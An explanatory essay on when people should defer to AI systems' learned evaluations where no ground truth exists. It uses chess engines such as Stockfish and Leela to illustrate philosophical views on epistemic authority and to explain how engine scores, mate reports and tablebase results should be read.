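# When to Defer to an AI's Learned Evaluations Where There Is No Ground Truth

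## Learned evaluations and the lack of ground truth

The Caro-Kann Defence is a chess opening in which White moves the king's pawn two squares and Black replies by moving the pawn in front of the queen's bishop one square. Chess engines, the programs that evaluate positions and choose moves, give White a small advantage in the resulting position. Kaufman (2024), in *What Your Engine is Trying to Tell You*, puts it at around +0.30, on a scale where 0.00 means level and +1.00 means White should win half the games. Kaufman is a grandmaster who worked for years on Komodo, one of the strongest engines.

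Suppose a player has defended the Caro-Kann for twenty years and thinks a position is equal for Black, but an engine evaluates it differently. Engines overtook the best human players nearly three decades ago, so the player is generally a much weaker judge of chess positions. But nobody can look up or prove the right answer for this position. The player could adopt the engine's evaluation, keep the old opinion or move partway, and it isn't obvious which of these is reasonable.

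The engine's score is a learned evaluation, which is a judgment by a model that learned its standards from data or from games against itself. No proof or exact table backs it. AI systems now produce such judgments on many subjects, from the odds of a future event to whether a court should grant bail. Often nobody can check them against the ground truth, meaning the correct answer. Chess is convenient for studying this problem because its engines are very strong, a few of its positions have exact answers, and later engines evaluate many positions differently than older ones did.

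The player should first check whether they and the engine actually disagree. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (Park, 2026) examined 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish, the leading engine, scored as almost exactly level, and which people had reached 16.1 million times on the website Lichess. People's results in these positions typically favored one side by about two percentage points, and the same lean tended to recur in a separate set of players. An engine's score describes play at the engine's level, so someone with twenty years of good results as Black may be right about games between people. Someone who means only that Black can hold a draw doesn't contradict a score of +0.30 either, since Kaufman reads scores between 0 and 1 as probable draws with perfect play. The hard case is when the player's and the engine's evaluations are about the same thing and still differ.

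### How an engine reaches a score

*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) traces the basic design to Claude Shannon, who in 1950 divided the choice of a move into evaluation and search. An evaluation function assigns a number to a position without trying any moves. Search plays out lines of moves and replies, applies the function to the position at the end of each line, and uses the resulting numbers to score the current position.

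Suppose White can play move A or move B, and Black has two replies to each. The evaluation function scores the positions after A at +0.5 and +0.1, and the positions after B at +0.3 and +0.4. Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, so A is worth +0.1 and B is worth +0.3. White therefore chooses B, and the current position scores +0.3. Programmers call this rule minimax. A minimax score is the evaluation of a later position, often many moves ahead, which the engine reached by assuming good play from both sides.

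No chess engine can search every line of play, so engines take shortcuts. The standard one, alpha-beta pruning, skips only branches that provably cannot change the result. Others rely on assumptions that can be wrong. One assumes that the player to move has at least one legal move that is better than passing, which is usually true in chess but fails in some endgames.

A chess engine stops searching at some depth, and its score can change if it searches further. In *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex*, Barthelemy (2025) ran Stockfish 17.1 on all 960 starting positions of Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-rank pieces. The normal starting position scored +0.28 at a depth of 30 half-moves. The shuffled position most favourable to White scored +0.81 at that depth but about +0.5 at depth 40. At depth 10, a different position had the highest score, +5.89, nearly all of which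 disappeared in deeper searches. The average over all the positions changed much less with depth than the extreme scores did.

### Hand-written and learned evaluation functions

For decades, people wrote evaluation functions by hand. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes the one used in the 2016 version of Stockfish. It checked a position for a long list of features, such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety, multiplied each by a weight, and added up the results. The score was v = φ(s)ᵀw, where φ(s) lists the features of position s and w lists the weights. A player who disagreed with the score could at least go through the terms and find the one they disagreed with.

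Their own program, AlphaZero, has no such list. A neural network takes in the position and returns a probability for each move and a value v, which estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 (a loss) through 0 (a draw) to +1 (a win). AlphaZero began with random play and trained on 44 million games against itself. After each game, training adjusted the network to reduce the squared error (z − v)², where z is the actual result. If the network had predicted 0.2 and the game ended in a win, the error was 0.64. After many such adjustments, v approximates the average result of AlphaZero's own games from that position. If both sides regularly missed the same defence in those games, the results would not show that the defence existed.

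AlphaZero also searches differently. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine on the same plan, repeats a short loop that its developers set out in Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*. The engine follows a path of moves from the current position to one it has not yet examined, gets the network's estimate for that position, and passes the estimate back along the path, updating an average at every position on the way. To choose each step of the path it takes the move with the highest Q + U. Here Q is the average so far for the move, and

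U = c · P · √N_total / (1 + N),

where P is the network's first guess at the probability of the move, N counts the visits to it so far, N_total counts the visits to the position before it, and c is a constant. A plausible move with few visits has a large U, so the engine tries it, and U shrinks as the visits mount up. At the end the engine plays the move it visited most. Leela's network gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and in the simplest version the engine subtracts the loss probability from the win probability to get the single number that it averages. Kaufman took his opening scores from Leela, so the +0.30 for the Caro-Kann rests on an average of this kind over many positions.

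Minimax and averaging treat mistakes differently. If, in the toy case, the function returned +0.3 for a position after move B whose true value was −0.8, White would play B and land in serious trouble, when A would have kept a small edge. One bad estimate out of four would decide both the move and the score. Silver and colleagues argue that minimax carries the largest errors to the top of the tree, while averaging over many positions tends to cancel them. Errors cancel only if some are too high and others too low. If a network overrates a whole type of position, the average over a thousand of them will also be too high.

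Stockfish combined the older search with a learned function. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that in August 2020 its developers added a small network that runs quickly on an ordinary processor. They had trained it on evaluations of millions of positions from searches of moderate depth, so it learned to predict what a search would conclude. In a test of 60,000 games, the version with the network scored about 63% against the version with the hand-written function. The developers removed the hand-written function in version 16.1, in 2024. Stockfish has reached the top of the engine championships despite the concerns Silver and colleagues had about minimax. For version 19, in 2026, the developers trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions that a Leela network had rescored. A player who consults both Stockfish and Leela about the Caro-Kann is therefore not getting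 two independent opinions.

### Verified results and speculative judgments

A verified result is backed by evidence that another person can check, such as a proof, an exact table, an exhaustive search or an observed outcome, while a speculative judgment has no such backing, however reliable its source.

In chess, ground truth is available for some positions but not others. For positions with few pieces, programmers have computed tablebases, which give the exact result with best play. They build these tables backwards from checkmate, as Marc Bourzutschky and Niklas Fiekas explain in Lichess' *Op1*. The tables cover positions with up to seven pieces, counting kings and pawns, and Bourzutschky and Fiekas have added some eight-piece positions. Their files take up 63 tebibytes and hold about 500 trillion positions, or 1.3% of the legal eight-piece positions. They do not expect full eight-piece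 tables any time soon. The Caro-Kann position has all thirty-two pieces on the board, which is far too many for a tablebase.

In one of their examples, a speculative judgment was later confirmed. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, the only move that drew was a bishop move into the corner of the board. Every opinion about that move, including the correct ones, was speculative for about thirty years, until the result was convincingly established. The eight-piece table now confirms it.

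So "speculative" describes the backing of a judgment, and a speculative judgment can still be a good one. Training on verified results doesn't make a learned evaluation verified. Lc0 checks positions from its training games against tablebases and corrects the data where needed, but the finished network's evaluation of an opening is still an estimate.

### Four ways the answer can be missing

*The truth is known only later.* Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, imagine a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup. Nobody can grade that forecast before the tournament ends. Even then, a single result shows little about whether 50% was the right number, and judging that requires a long series of forecasts. The result also comes too late for anyone who has to act before the event.

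*The truth exists but is out of reach.* Most chess positions belong here. With perfect play, the Caro-Kann is a win for White, a draw or a win for Black. Silver and colleagues report the common belief that chess as a whole is a draw, but settling the question by computation is far beyond any existing machine. Fluri and colleagues give an example from the courts. If a judge keeps a suspect in jail because a model predicts another crime, nobody can observe whether the suspect would have committed it. More computing power would not help, because testing the prediction would have required releasing the suspect.

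*Only the total result can be checked.* The result of a chess game doesn't show which moves were good, because the winner may have made several errors that the loser failed to exploit. Similarly, a doctor might change a patient's diet, two drugs and the dose of a third in the same week. If the patient recovers, that suggests the treatment as a whole worked, but it doesn't show whether any one change helped or did harm.

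*People dispute whether there is a fact at all.* If two readers disagree about which of two novels is better, some philosophers will say that one reader is mistaken, and others will say that there is no fact about which is better. Some moral questions divide people in the same way. Fluri and colleagues note that people may simply disagree about the right legal decision, especially where fairness is at stake. Disagreement alone does not prove that no fact exists, since people also disagree about how good the Caro-Kann is, even though this chess opening has a definite result under perfect play.

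One sentence can mix several kinds of claim. "The Caro-Kann is a good defence" may mean that Black can force a draw, which we can't verify. It may also mean that club players score well with it, which anyone can check by counting results, or that its positions are pleasant to play, which is a matter of taste. An engine's strength is directly relevant to the claim about the draw, much less to the one about club players, and hardly at all to the matter of taste.

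### What a strong record does and does not settle

To defer to a source is to adopt its judgment because the source is reliable, without checking its reasons. A person often cannot check the reasons behind a learned evaluation, because they are encoded in a network's weights.

Calibration is the match between confidence and success. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% probability, about seventy of them should happen. A person's trust in a source is well calibrated when it matches how often the source is right. Ciancarini and Pareschi, who mapped 84 groups of chess studies published from 2023 to 2026, list calibration among the topics researchers have explored least.

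Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's wrong output, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. An observer who sees the Caro-Kann player overrule the engine once cannot tell whether the player is showing sound judgment or algorithm aversion. The observer would need to know the right answer, or at least have a record of how well the player and the engine each do over many such cases.

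Chess engines have a superb record of winning games, but a program wins by making fewer or smaller mistakes than its opponent. The 2016 version of Stockfish was the reigning engine champion and far stronger than any human, yet it was still wrong about many positions. AlphaZero played it a hundred times, won 28 games and lost none.

Winning also depends on ranking moves, which is different from measuring the size of an advantage. Suppose an evaluation function ran 0.2 too high for White in every position. Minimax would make the same comparisons, except for some involving checkmates and forced draws, which have fixed values. The engine would therefore play nearly the same moves and win nearly the same games. So its victories are good evidence about which move to play, but weaker evidence on the disputed question of whether White's edge in the Caro-Kann is +0.30 or +0.10.

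Fluri and colleagues found that Leela's evaluations were usually consistent with one another, but that it also made plain blunders. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and estimated Black's winning chances at 68%. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move gave White a chance to checkmate. The researchers had limited Leela to searching 400 positions per evaluation, a small number but enough for superhuman play.

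The player can also cite a precedent. Vladimir Kramnik relied on the Berlin Defence when he took the world title from Kasparov in 2000, although the top engines of the day gave White +0.35 to +0.40 in its main line. Kaufman reports that current engines give +0.10 to +0.15, and he agrees with Kramnik. But by Kaufman's account, engines of that period were poor at positional judgment, which weakens the precedent. The evaluation scale has also changed since then, the new score is itself an estimate, and the player in the example is presumably weaker than Kramnik.

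Even a fallible engine can be much more likely to be right than a player who disagrees with it. Suppose, using invented figures, that on questions with two possible answers the engine is right 95% of the time and the player 75%, and that their mistakes are independent. The engine is right and the player wrong in 0.95 × 0.25 = 23.75% of cases, and the reverse holds in 0.05 × 0.75 = 3.75%. When they disagree, the engine is therefore right about 86% of the time, down from 95% overall. If the player learned from engines and tends to share their mistakes, the engine's odds are higher still. To lower those odds, the player needs evidence specific to the position, such as a score that keeps drifting as the search deepens, or a line of play that changes the engine's evaluation once the player enters the moves.

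## Philosophical arguments for and against deferring

The Caro-Kann player has reasons for thinking that Black is equal, such as a plan that has worked for years and some lines analysed at home. Then the engine gives White +0.30. Philosophers disagree about what the player should do with those reasons. According to the preemption view, the verdict of a more reliable source should replace them. According to the total evidence view, the player should weigh the verdict together with them, perhaps as a very strong reason.

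### The case for replacing one's own reasons

Preemption comes from political philosophy. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, argued that an order from a legitimate authority replaces the reasons people would otherwise weigh for themselves. Linda Zagzebski applied the idea to belief in her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012). On her account, an authority's belief gives us a reason to believe the same thing, and this reason replaces our other reasons. She compares this to stopping at a red light because the law requires it. The driver may also be in a hurry and fear a fine, but neither affects the decision. The authorities she discusses are usually people, but she also allows objects and even strategies, so her theory can cover a chess engine.

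Under her test, I should treat a source as an authority if I judge, as carefully as I can, that I am more likely to reach the truth by following it than by working out the answer myself. The player can hardly deny that the engine passes this test for most chess positions.

Although Keren defends preemption, he points out in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* that the parallel with politics has a limit. A law that tells everyone to drive on the left creates a new reason to do so, whereas an authority on a matter of fact can only pass on good reasons it already has. The engine's score doesn't improve White's position, and if the network's training gave it no good basis for +0.30, the player gains nothing by adopting the number.

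The main argument for preemption concerns track records. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, quotes Raz's version before attacking it. To illustrate it with invented figures, suppose the engine is wrong on 10% of a set of yes/no questions and the player on 30%. The player answers each question alone, then gives the engine's answer some extra weight. Raz says the player's error rate falls to 10% on the questions where the player ends up agreeing with the engine, but stays at 30% on those where they still disagree. The overall rate is a mixture of the two, and it falls to 10% only if the player never contradicts the engine.

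Zagzebski supports the argument with experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, and the subject has to predict the next flash. Rats always pick green and are right 75% of the time. People pick green on about 75% of the trials, and if their guesses are otherwise random, they are right only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. Someone who occasionally departs from a good source on a hunch loses accuracy in the same way.

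### Objections to the track-record argument

Lackey replies that even if the player should always follow the engine, that doesn't mean the player should set aside any other reasons. The engine's verdict might be strong enough to outweigh them every time. Setting those reasons aside and weighing them would then produce the same answers, so a track record gives no reason to prefer either policy.

Lackey also denies that always following the authority is the best policy. A person would do better to follow it except when they know it is wrong or its claim is highly doubtful. For example, a club player who sees that Leela's rook move allows White to give checkmate should not play it, however strong Leela is.

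A defender of preemption can answer that such a policy helps only people who can reliably pick out the authority's mistakes. If the player can do that for some group of questions, the engine isn't the better judge of those questions, and the player shouldn't have treated it as an authority on them. Raz's argument already includes a similar condition, because he assumes that the person has no other relevant information. The dispute then depends on whether people can tell which cases are exceptions. They can with a forced checkmate, because they can check it move by move, but they have no such way to check a feeling that Black is fine in the Caro-Kann.

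Outrageous claims cause a related problem. If a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour, the patient should refuse. Zagzebski agrees, and explains that the patient has less trust in their judgment that the doctor is a good guide than in their belief that nobody should take so many pills. Lackey objects that this comparison is what she means by weighing evidence. If the patient had set aside everything else they knew about pills, the advice would not seem outrageous.

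Jäger's handbook chapter *Epistemic Authority* (2022) discusses Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann's attempt to repair the preemption view. Suppose an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye tonight, but a layperson sees nothing in a clear sky. Constantin and Grundmann say that the layperson may rely on their own eyes, because the question has moved outside the astronomer's field of authority. Jäger finds that this has an odd consequence. If the layperson does see the comet, the question has moved outside the field in the same way, so the astronomer loses authority over it by being proved right.

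### Weighing the verdict with one's own reasons

Lackey proposes treating experts as advisors instead. Jurors hear expert witnesses for both sides and weigh their testimony against the rest of the evidence. If expert testimony replaced the jurors' other reasons, they would have little to do.

Jäger favors weighing because authorities don't know everything. He retells a story from the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot had to plan a long flight. After careful calculation, Bocheński proposed to fly at 9,500 feet along one route. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to take another route at 5,500 feet, and took off without explaining. Bocheński eventually followed him. The instructor knew the route by heart, but nothing in the story suggests that he had considered Bocheński's calculations. Preemption would still require Bocheński to ignore them.

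Preemption seems strangest when the authority agrees with you. Katherine Dormandy, as Jäger reports, considers a person who has a good reason r for believing p and then learns a, the fact that an authority also believes p. Under preemption, this person should stop relying on r. Dormandy argues that r and a together can support the belief better than a alone, or P(p | a and r) > P(p | a), provided that the reasons are independent and neither makes the other less likely.

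Defenders of preemption reply that this counts r twice, since the authority has probably already taken r into account. Jäger doubts that the objection works in general, but it has some force in chess. If the player trusts Black's position because of a line from a book, and the book's author checked that line with an engine, the engine's agreement adds little evidence.

Some critics of preemption accept it in certain cases. Jäger counts himself and Dormandy among these moderates, who accept that a person with no idea of the answer may reasonably adopt the one given by a source known to be highly reliable. He also thinks that a good authority should help people understand a subject, partly by showing them where their own reasons went wrong. For example, a chess player who only copies down an engine's evaluation of +0.30 does not learn why White is better.

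### What a disagreement shows

The earlier calculation about the engine and the player applies to any two sources that answer a yes/no question, provided that both answers were equally likely beforehand, each source is equally reliable on both, and their errors are independent. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and a person 70%. The system alone is right in 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 of all cases, and the person alone in 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. When they disagree, the system is therefore right with probability 0.27/0.34, or about 79%. Both are right in 0.63 of cases and both are wrong in 0.03, so when they agree, they are right with probability 0.63/0.66, or about 95%.

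One step in Raz's argument needs correcting. He assumed that a player's usual error rate applies when the player contradicts the authority, but disagreements aren't a representative sample of cases. In this example, a player who contradicts the system is wrong 79% of the time instead of the usual 30%, which strengthens the argument for following the system. But a player who ignores their own opinion will be 90% confident in every case, when they should be 95% confident after an agreement and 79% after a disagreement. They will give the same answers as a player who weighs both opinions, but their confidence will be less accurate, which matters when they are deciding whether an opening needs another week of analysis.

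More opinions can also change whether to defer. Given the system's record, the odds are 9 to 1 that its answer is right. Each disagreement from a person who is right 70% of the time multiplies those odds by 3/7. If three such people independently reach the opposite answer, the odds fall to 243 to 343, or a 41% probability that the system is right. If all three took their answer from the same book, they should count as roughly one opinion.

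Now suppose the person is right 95% of the time on this class of case. The two products become 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, so the system is right with probability 0.045/0.14, or about 32%. The person should now keep their own answer, even though the system is as accurate as before.

The calculation depends on each source's reliability on the class of case in question, which can differ from its overall reliability. Suppose the system's 90% is an average of 95% on nine-tenths of the questions and 45% on the remaining tenth. If the person is still right 70% of the time on that tenth, the system is right in only 26% of their disagreements there. Discovering the weak class requires an answer key, so that each class can be scored separately. Without one, nobody can rule out that the 90% comes entirely from questions of a different kind. The player has the same difficulty, because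 nobody has checked their judgments of the Caro-Kann against the right answers either.

### Deference as an equation

Full deference has a standard formal definition. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, says that a person treats a source as an expert if, for any claim H in the source's field,

P(H | the source's credence in H is x) = x.

A credence is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, and P stands for the person's own credences. If I treat a weather forecaster as an expert and learn that her probability for rain is 60%, mine becomes 60% too, whatever it was before.

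Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, connects this equation with calibration. Adopting a calibrated source's figure means adopting a known frequency. Someone who defers to an uncalibrated expert is treating that expert as calibrated. Roussos thinks this can be reasonable because, although we know real experts are imperfect, we often don't know which way they err and can still expect to do better with their figures than with our own. That expectation is a belief about the expert's reliability, which is hard to test where nobody can check the answers.

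Elga thinks that full deference is rarely justified, because it requires adopting the source's opinion whatever that opinion might be. He would believe a forecaster who was confident of snow, but if she were confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy. People should also be less than certain that they can pick good advisors.

*Deference done better* reports that the equation also leads to inconsistency when experts doubt their own reliability. The paper proposes that deferring to someone means preferring to make any decision with their opinions instead of one's own. On this definition, a player who would let the engine choose every move in an important game defers to it about moves, though the same player might not bet on its estimate of White's advantage.

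There are two reasons why a source might deserve deference. Hall, in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, distinguishes a database expert, who has more information, from an analyst expert, who is better at judging what the information supports. Someone may be the second without being the first. Elga imagines that he has secretly seeded the clouds, and that the forecaster, who doesn't know this, gives rain a 5% chance. He shouldn't adopt her 5%, but he can still rely on her judgment by asking what she would think if she knew about the seeding. He calls this treating her as a guru:

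P(H | the source has credences P′) = P′(H | X),

where X is the extra information.

A chess engine is mainly an analyst expert, since the player can see the same board. The player may still have found a long line of play that the engine's search missed. In practice, the player can treat the engine as a guru by entering those moves and letting it evaluate the resulting position. A doctor often can't do this with a diagnostic system. If a patient mentions something the system can't take as input, the doctor has to estimate how it would have changed the output.

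### Lange's conditions for deferring to AI

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) is about when people should defer to AI systems that outperform human experts. Lange sees the appeal of preemption here, because some systems are very accurate in narrow fields and don't get tired. But he argues that three familiar objections to preemption become more serious with AI.

One objection to deferring is that authorities can overlook things. Users who see a system succeed repeatedly but can't see how it reasons may assume that it has already considered whatever they know. Another objection comes from Lackey, who worries that people raised in a white supremacist group will judge its leaders to be the best guides to the truth, and that preemption would then require them to ignore the evidence against those leaders. Lange thinks that AI can entrench errors more subtly, because it shapes what people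 see and shows no hesitation or self-doubt. Chess engines are a partial exception, since their scores may visibly change as the search deepens.

Lange's third objection is that preemption makes people give up good reasons and get none in return. A doctor who drops their own reasoning in favour of an unexplained diagnosis depends on the system without understanding the case. Lackey adds that people who later lose faith in an authority may have no other evidence left. A chess player who gave up the Berlin Defence in 2000 because of the engines' scores, and forgot why it had seemed sound, would have had no other evidence to go on when those scores came down.

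Lange therefore recommends a total evidence view. Once a system has shown that it is reliable, users should defer to it by default, but they should withhold or reconsider deference in any of these situations:

- **Domain mismatch:** the question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system.
- **Signs of unreliability:** evidence suggests systematic bias or recurring errors.
- **Conflicting authority:** a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
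- **Novel evidence:** the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange describes the system's output as one reason among others, but this procedure is closer to all-or-nothing. If none of the conditions applies, the user defers, much as preemption would require. In the example above, a user who weighed the opinions would become 79% confident in the system's answer, whereas Lange's procedure doesn't produce intermediate levels of confidence.

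### Applying the conditions without an answer key

Domain mismatch is hard to judge when there is no ground truth. If validating a system means comparing its output with correct answers, then questions without checkable answers always fall outside the validated domain, and users should never defer on them. A looser definition would accept validation on similar questions. For example, programmers can test a chess engine on positions with seven pieces, but a player needs some reason to think that success there carries over to an opening with thirty-two. Only large mismatches are easy to spot, such as asking an engine built for ordinary chess about a variant with different rules.

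To find recurring errors, users normally have to know which answers were errors. Elga considers it absurd for someone to conclude that they are better than an advisor just by noting their disagreements and assuming that the advisor made most of the mistakes. A player does this by marking the engine wrong whenever it rates the Caro-Kann poorly, and a coach does it by marking the player wrong whenever the player disagrees with the engine. Some signs of error don't require an answer key, such as the contradictory evaluations that Fluri and colleagues looked for. Contradictions can show that a system has made a mistake, but checking for them misses errors that are consistent with each other.

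Comparing two authorities' outputs is enough to show whether they conflict. Deciding whether the second is comparably reliable is harder, and again raises the question of track records. Agreement may be only weak evidence that they are right, because engines can learn from each other's evaluations.

Novel evidence is the easiest condition to apply, because the user needs to know what information the system received but not the right answer. A doctor can often tell that a system never received some fact about the patient. In chess this condition will seldom affect the evaluation of a position, but it matters for practical questions. For example, an engine that learned only from its own games has no information about how club players fare in the Caro-Kann.

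Lange expects few current systems to qualify as authorities. They would need sustained accuracy in their field, continuing checks on their reliability, and a way for users to notice when a condition for withholding deference applies. He thinks narrow medical imaging systems can come close after rigorous clinical validation. A system whose answers nobody can check would struggle to meet even the accuracy requirement, so the default of deferring would not apply to it. But that doesn't entitle users to keep their own opinions. The player's judgment of the Caro-Kann is also unvalidated, and the player is worse at chess than the AI. If neither source has a record on the question, the player still has to estimate how reliable each is and weigh them accordingly.

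### Whether an AI system can be an authority

Some philosophers think this debate applies only to people. Lange attributes to Alvin Goldman the view that an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons for them. Rico Hauswald argues that some AI systems can be authorities, because authority depends on being in a better position to provide reliable knowledge. Lange agrees with Hauswald. Some systems already seem to play the role of authorities, and he takes this as a reason to reject definitions that require beliefs.

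Ferrario and colleagues (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack, however accurate their predictions are. But they say a person who has successfully made a system part of their own thinking can form a hybrid agent with it, and this hybrid can be both an expert and an authority.

Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2026), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, similarly argue that as long as medicine seeks causes, doctors should treat AI as a useful tool and not as an authority. They hold that doctors' authority rests on a scientific method that looks for causes, whereas medical AI offers accurate correlations.

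*The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a Virginia Tech thesis, takes a third position. It proposes modeling AI systems as if they were human witnesses, without claiming that they have the intentions that real testimony requires. We could then use what philosophers know about trusting people to reason about trusting AI, without redefining authority or testimony.

The calculation about disagreements uses only the reliability of each source, so it would work equally well for a thermometer, which understands nothing. But understanding matters when nobody has tested a source on the type of question at hand. If a doctor knows why a treatment works, there is some reason to expect their judgment to hold up with an unusual patient. A system that has only learned correlations may do well on patients like those in its data but fail on others, and its accuracy so far doesn't settle whether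 it will.

### How a novice can identify an expert

Goldman also asked how novices can tell which supposed experts to trust. Lackey quotes Sarah McGrath's observation that this is easiest when there is an independent check that all sides accept. McGrath thinks we have no such check for moral questions. Chess players have one for playing strength, because anyone can count wins, but not for the exact value of an opening.

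*The emergent basis of expert trust* describes a computer model in which simulated agents learn whom to trust. The agents can't observe the world directly and depend entirely on one another. Each gives more weight to peers who outperform it, so over many rounds the agents increasingly defer to the better performers. This shows that novices can find experts without understanding the subject, but they still need some feedback about who did better.

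Lackey suggests judging advisors by other qualities as well. A novice can often tell whether an advisor explains the subject clearly, takes questions seriously and gives good arguments, even when the novice can't tell who is right. But a mistaken advisor may also be clear and patient, and a novice may be a poor judge of arguments. Lackey's suggestion works best when the novice can test part of the explanation. A chess engine can't explain why it scores the Caro-Kann in White's favor, but it can display the moves it predicts, and the player can try other replies for Black and see whether the score changes.

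## What engine scores mean and why engines disagree

An engine displays several numbers with its moves. Some are always estimates, some can show a proved result, and the main score can be either.

### Reading an engine's output

An engine sends its results to a website or chess program as lines of text. In a sample from Stockfish's *UCI & Commands*, one line about the starting position includes "depth 5", "score cp 58" and "wdl 140 859 1". The user normally sees that score as +0.58. Five items in the output affect how far to trust it:

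| Item | What it reports | Proved or estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Centipawn score (cp) | How good the position is for one side | An estimate, apart from special codes for tablebase wins and losses |
| Mate in N | A forced checkmate in N moves | A proved result, if the search missed no defence |
| Depth | How many half-moves ahead the search has nominally reached | Neither, since it measures effort |
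| Tablebase hits | How many positions the search has looked up in exact tables | Neither, since the score may still rest on estimates |
| WDL | Chances of a win, a draw and a loss, out of 1,000 | An estimate |

After 1.g4 e5 2.f3, Stockfish reports mate in one, and anyone can confirm that Black's queen gives checkmate on h4. A longer mate takes more trust, because the engine prints a single line of moves in which the losing side tries one defence, but a proof has to answer every defence. A user who doubts a mate score can enter other defences and see whether the mate still holds.

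An estimate can turn into a mate score as the search deepens. In another sample, Stockfish scored the position −5.36 and then −5.51 for the side to move. At depth 7 the score changed to checkmate in two moves.

Engines have sometimes announced a forced mate but printed a line that doesn't demonstrate it. *matetrack*, by the Stockfish developer known as vondele, collects 6,554 positions with known forced mates and checks engines' output on them. In a sample run with very short searches, Stockfish 16 found 524 of the mates but printed 600 faulty lines along the way. A faulty line might stop too early, allow a draw or contain an illegal move. The announced mate may still be correct, but the user can't verify it from that line. According to the release notes for Stockfish 17, the engine now prints every move up to checkmate. The developers are still correcting rarer cases. In March 2026 they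 began to label some mate scores from interrupted searches as inexact, according to *Dev Builds » 20260318-1949* (2026) on Next Chess Move, a site that tests new builds of Stockfish and reprints the developers' notes.

An engine that reports a mate in nine may also have missed a mate in six. In an August 2026 test in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260824-1629* (2026), a new build searched a million positions for each of the 6,554 problems. It found a mate in 3,700 of them, but the shortest one in only 2,457. It found no mate in the 2,854 remaining problems, so the lack of a mate score is poor evidence that no mate exists. Newer versions aren't always better at finding mates. Uski's *Mate solving test SF19, SF18 and SF11* gave three versions of Stockfish ten seconds on each of the 600 longest mates. Stockfish 11, which still had a hand-written evaluation function, solved 288, while the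 much stronger Stockfish 19 solved 243.

Stockfish reaches high depths by discarding most moves, so it misses some short mates that a slower, more thorough program would find. At depth 50, version 15.1 considered about 1.5 moves per half-move on average, where a typical position offers 20 to 40. A search that examined every move to depth 9 would find every mate in five, but such a search could reach only depth 8 or 10 in practice, according to an estimate in Stockfish's documentation. Depth figures from two engines aren't comparable, because each engine discards different moves.

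### Proved results that look like estimates

Tablebase results cause the most confusion, because Stockfish prints them in the same field as its estimates. A score of 200.00 means the position is a tablebase win, and 199.50 means the engine has found a forced way to reach one within 50 half-moves. So +12.00 is a very confident estimate and +199.50 means a proved win, but both look like large advantages. A user in the forum thread *Problem with Syzygy bases* found it strange that Stockfish gave such a score even though its line of moves ended in checkmate. The engine had found a tablebase win without working out the mate, then used the table to fill in the remaining moves.

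Draws are harder to interpret than wins and losses because Stockfish's source code has separate formats for mates and for tablebase wins and losses, but none for a proved draw. A tablebase draw therefore appears as 0.00, the same score as a position that the engine merely estimates to be level. Counting tablebase hits doesn't tell them apart, because the search may have looked up thousands of endgames in side lines while the main line ends in an ordinary position that the network evaluated.

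Even an exact result depends on the rules. Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so some forced wins take too long and can be drawn instead. Stockfish has a setting that ignores the rule, for correspondence games played without it, so the same position can be a proved win or a proved draw depending on the setting.

Kaufman considers tablebases overrated because engines play endgames nearly as well without them. But tablebases also let users know which scores are exact, provided the display labels those scores separately.

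### Why +1.00 now means a 50% chance of winning

An advantage of +1.00 used to mean roughly an extra pawn. After Stockfish adopted a neural network, its scores no longer corresponded to pawns and began to drift. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022) lists the score at which Stockfish won half its games against itself. It was 1.13 in June 2020, 1.34 in April 2022 and 1.67 in July 2022. Someone comparing scores from two versions could therefore think that the newer one evaluates a position differently when only the scale has changed.

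In November 2022 Stockfish's developers set the scale so that +1.00 always means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. Nearly all the other games are draws. Leela adopted the same convention in 2023, as Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) explains.

To fit the curve, Stockfish's developers use games from their testing system, in which each side has one minute plus 0.6 seconds per move. For each position they record the engine's internal value v, the material on the board and the result of the game. They then look for the curve that best predicts the results:

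W(v) = 1 / (1 + exp((a − v) / b)).

W is the probability of a win, a is the internal value at which the engine wins half its games, and b controls how gradually the probability rises. The same formula with −v gives the probability of a loss, and the remainder is the probability of a draw. The displayed score is v/a, so it equals 1.00 when v = a. Both a and b depend on material, counted as 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen.

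The developers refit the curve from time to time. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) describes a refit on 1 September 2026 that used 109 million positions from about two million games, all played by versions from the previous two weeks. With 58 points of material on the board, the constant *a* fell from 385 to 304. The January refit had only raised it from 377 to 385 (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260115-2119*, 2026). The newest versions were winning half their games from positions that showed only +0.78 under the old constant, so those positions now show +1.00.

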